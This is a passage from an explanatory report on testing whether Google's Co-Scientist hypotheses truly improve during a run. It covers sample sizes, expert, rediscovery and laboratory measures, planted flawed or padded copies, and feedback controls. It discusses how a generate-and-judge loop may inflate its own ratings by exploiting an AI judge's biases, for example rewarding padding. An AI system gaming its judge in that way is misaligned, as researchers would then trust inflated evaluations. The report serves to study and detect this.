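The pairs should also come from many research goals. If the results for pairs from one goal correlate at 0.1, then m pairs from that goal provide only as much information as m / (1 + 0.1 × (m − 1)) independent pairs. This never exceeds 10, however large m is, so the 15 expert-set goals could provide at most the equivalent of 150 independent pairs. With all 203 goals, each of the 194 pairs could come from a different goal, although finding experts for that many goals would be harder.

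For laboratory tests, the outcome is a success rate. To tell a rate of p1 in one group from p2 in another, each group needs

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)))² / (p1 − p2)²

hypotheses, where p̄ is the average of p1 and p2. Telling 50% from 30% takes about 93 per group, or 186 in total. Telling 50% from 40% takes nearly 390 per group.

The four-group design is efficient because it uses each hypothesis in both the early-late and the high-low comparison. With 47 hypotheses in each group, 188 tests could detect a 20-point difference in either comparison. But the early-late comparison averages over high-rated and low-rated hypotheses, and comparing only the high-rated ones would still take 93 from each period. Finding out whether the judge became less reliable during the run would take about four times as many tests as the original 188 for an effect of the same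 size.

### Which external measure to use

| Measure | Meaning of "better" | Cost and delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded expert preference | Worth pursuing, novel | Moderate; weeks | Whether the hypothesis is true |
| Rediscovery of later results | True, and important enough to publish | Low once researchers have collected the answers | Good hypotheses that nobody has published |
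| Truth that a table or program can check | True | Very low; minutes | Whether the result carries over to open questions |
| Laboratory experiment | True in the system tested, and testable in practice | High; months or longer | Novelty, and effects outside that system |

Expert preference is the easiest measure to collect for the kind of hypotheses Co-Scientist writes. The Stanford study paid $50 per review. At that rate for each hypothesis read, comparing 194 pairs would cost $19,400. Carrying out 186 ideas at that study's cost of about $2,900 each would cost roughly $540,000.

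Experts can notice a benefit from more elaborate generation. *Ideation Arena* (2026) calculates Elo ratings from experts' votes on pairs of research ideas. One agent considers several research directions, selects among them and writes a structured proposal. It was rated 177 points above the language model it uses, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. This is encouraging for Google's claim, but the study compares two systems, not early and late output from one run. It also measures only experts' opinions of proposals, which hardly predicted how the projects turned out in the Stanford study.

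Testing for rediscovery avoids relying on experts' opinions but rejects many reasonable answers. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems from 1,214 machine-learning papers. A model judge rated more than 70% of the solutions successful, but fewer than 19% matched the published approach. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had also written some of the solutions. In a separate blind study, 20 researchers compared model solutions with published ones for problems newer than the models' training data. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution was more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons. Counting every mismatch as a failure would therefore exclude many solutions that experts like, although nobody had tested whether those solutions worked.

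A low success rate also increases the sample size needed. Distinguishing a 20% rediscovery rate from a 10% rate takes about 199 hypotheses per group. Co-Scientist would need to run again on new goals, with its web search limited to papers that predate the answers so it couldn't look them up. The preprint benchmark that Gottweis and colleagues built could supply some of the questions.

Tasks with answers in a table are the best place to start, because researchers could check thousands of hypotheses with little effort. They could run a Co-Scientist-style tournament on the two machine-learning tables that Yang and Shi used and track the share of true claims from bucket to bucket. If ratings rose while that share stayed flat or fell, the result would prove that this kind of loop can inflate its scores, but not that Co-Scientist's ratings are inflated for ALS, where the judge relies on different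 knowledge.

Laboratory tests come closest to measuring what scientists want to know. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible, which is probably true for most of their goals, but drug repurposing is an exception. A standard laboratory plate has 384 wells, enough to test 186 drugs in duplicate at a single dose, with 12 wells left for controls. A proper study would need more plates to cover several doses and cell lines, but it would still be a fairly small screen.

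The test would have to account for hypotheses that propose the same drug. If an early and a late hypothesis both propose binimetinib for leukemia, they will get the same result when tested on cells in a dish, even if the late one has much better reasoning. A positive result would also support only the conclusion that the drug affects those cells. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against treating a hypothesis that is ready for experiments as a broader discovery.

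### Cheaper partial checks

Google could have a frozen model from another company compare early and late hypotheses after the run. If the late hypotheses no longer scored higher, the original rise would probably reflect adaptation to Gemini's biases as a judge. If they still scored higher, either real improvement or an error shared by both models could explain it. The model would also need to judge each set more than once. When Yang and Shi had Claude Opus score the same runs twice, the two totals for individual runs agreed poorly (correlations from −0.22 to 0.62), although the averages were reproducible.

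Including the same texts in every tournament would anchor the rating scale. The expert guesses in the 15-goal study partly did this. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace the causes of problems in data, rates every agent against the same frozen pool of tasks. According to the paper, ratings are comparable only when the tasks, tools, prompt, budget and starting rating are the same.

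The references for Co-Scientist should include hypotheses that experiments have confirmed and plausible ones that experiments have refuted, with all the results too recent to be in Gemini's training data. The hypotheses should also differ widely in quality. Huang and Zhou gave a model similar papers with known scores as a guide, but those papers covered a narrow range, and the model's scores correlated less with human reviewers' scores (0.369) than they did without the papers (0.422).

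Anchoring works very well when a measurement decides the winner of each match. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) rated game-playing agents by comparing their scores on a fixed set of games, with a random player's rating set to zero. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 241 points in one game and 224 in another. These gains show real improvement because the game determines the scores. When a language model is the judge, an anchor shows only that the judge's preference has moved relative to a fixed text.

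Researchers can plant altered copies of hypotheses in the tournament, some with a deliberate flaw, such as an ALS drug that can't reach the brain, and others with padding that adds no content. The share of matches that padded copies win against their originals would show how many rating points the judge gives for padding. Planting flawed copies of both early and late hypotheses would show whether the judge misses more flaws as the run goes on. The copies should stay out of the Evolution agent's pool, unless the aim is to see whether a flaw spreads. This check can find only the biases that someone thought to test.

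As a control, Gemini could generate many hypotheses independently and have the same judge pick the best, using as many tokens as Co-Scientist. Both sets of winners would then need to be scored on an external measure. If the control's winners scored as high as Co-Scientist's, Co-Scientist's loop would have added nothing beyond selection. This control can't show whether the tournament ratings are accurate.

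Judging methods need the same control. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Scoring each paper once took 232 calls and gave a correlation of 0.422 with human scores. An Elo tournament took 1,160 calls and gave a correlation of 0.410, which was not significantly different. The tournament did have one advantage, because direct scoring left 87 papers tied for the highest score, with no way to choose among them. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak judge by current standards.

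### A proposal based on software testing

In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose tests that cover much of this design. They compare AI research with fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. A fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code, but reports a bug only when a separate check detects a failure. They argue that Co-Scientist's Elo rating should likewise guide the search, while an experiment decides whether a hypothesis is right.

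They propose three controlled comparisons. The first keeps the pool of candidates fixed and tests whether a signal such as Elo predicts results not used in the search. This is the high-low half of the design above. The second compares a search that uses feedback with repeated sampling at equal cost, and the third tests whether independent validation reduces false discoveries. None directly compares early and late output from the same run.

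He and colleagues have not run these comparisons on Co-Scientist, but they cite two precedents. Across many programs, fuzzers that reached more code tended to find more bugs, but the fuzzer with the widest coverage did not always find the most. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, agents choose their final solution by its score on validation data. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, though part of that gain comes from picking the luckiest result.

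While an agent searched for the laws of a simulated physics world, they also told it how badly its current theory fitted the data and which conditions it had already explored. With this information, the agent noticed the poor fit and looked for a missing property of the particles. Its explanation scored 1.0 on the hidden assessment, compared with 0.4 without the information. He and colleagues ran each version once and present the result as a demonstration that the approach can work.

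### Returning experimental results to the system

Several groups are working on systems that learn from experiments during a run. In Murphy (2026), *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes mathematical models of a system, but data determine how much weight each one gets. If two models start equally likely and an observed result is four times as probable under the first, the first becomes four times as likely as the second. The agent then chooses the experiment on which the remaining models disagree most. Persuasive writing can't raise a model's weight, but the method works only for hypotheses that predict numbers.

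Feedback can also improve the proposals themselves. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a system that return different information to the model proposing hypotheses. Prediction error was lowest when the model saw both the current weights and the remaining errors in the fit, and highest when it saw neither. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studies language models that choose which genes to disrupt in CRISPR screens to find out what the genes do. It reports that all the models performed worse without the results of earlier rounds, although an earlier study found that several such agents hardly responded to feedback.

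The benefit is less clear when measurements are scarce. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tests a language model that adjusts a search after small batches of laboratory measurements. On randomly divided data from 36 assays, predictions scored slightly lower on a measure of ranking accuracy with the adjustments (0.590) than without them (0.603). On a harder division of the data, they scored 0.060 higher with the adjustments.

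Any such study should copy a control used by Yang and Shi, who let GPT-6 Astra choose 100 small experiments before writing its claims, then gave it the real results, shuffled results or none. On NAS-Bench-201, about 50% of its claims were true with real results, 19% with shuffled ones and 69% with none. GPT was therefore using the results, but they led it to make bolder claims, which were more often wrong than those it made without results. On HPOBench, the figures were about 95%, 58% and 90%. Even on HPOBench, asking once for 40 claims, with no experiments, produced about as many true claims that went beyond the panel's expectations and used a third fewer tokens.

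Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology is slow, costly and only partly informative. They envisage AI systems that keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. If Google added each hypothesis's rating and time bucket to such a record, laboratories that use Co-Scientist could gradually collect the data for the four-group study. The laboratories would also need to test some randomly chosen early and low-rated hypotheses, because a record of top-ranked successes would have the same gap as the existing laboratory results.
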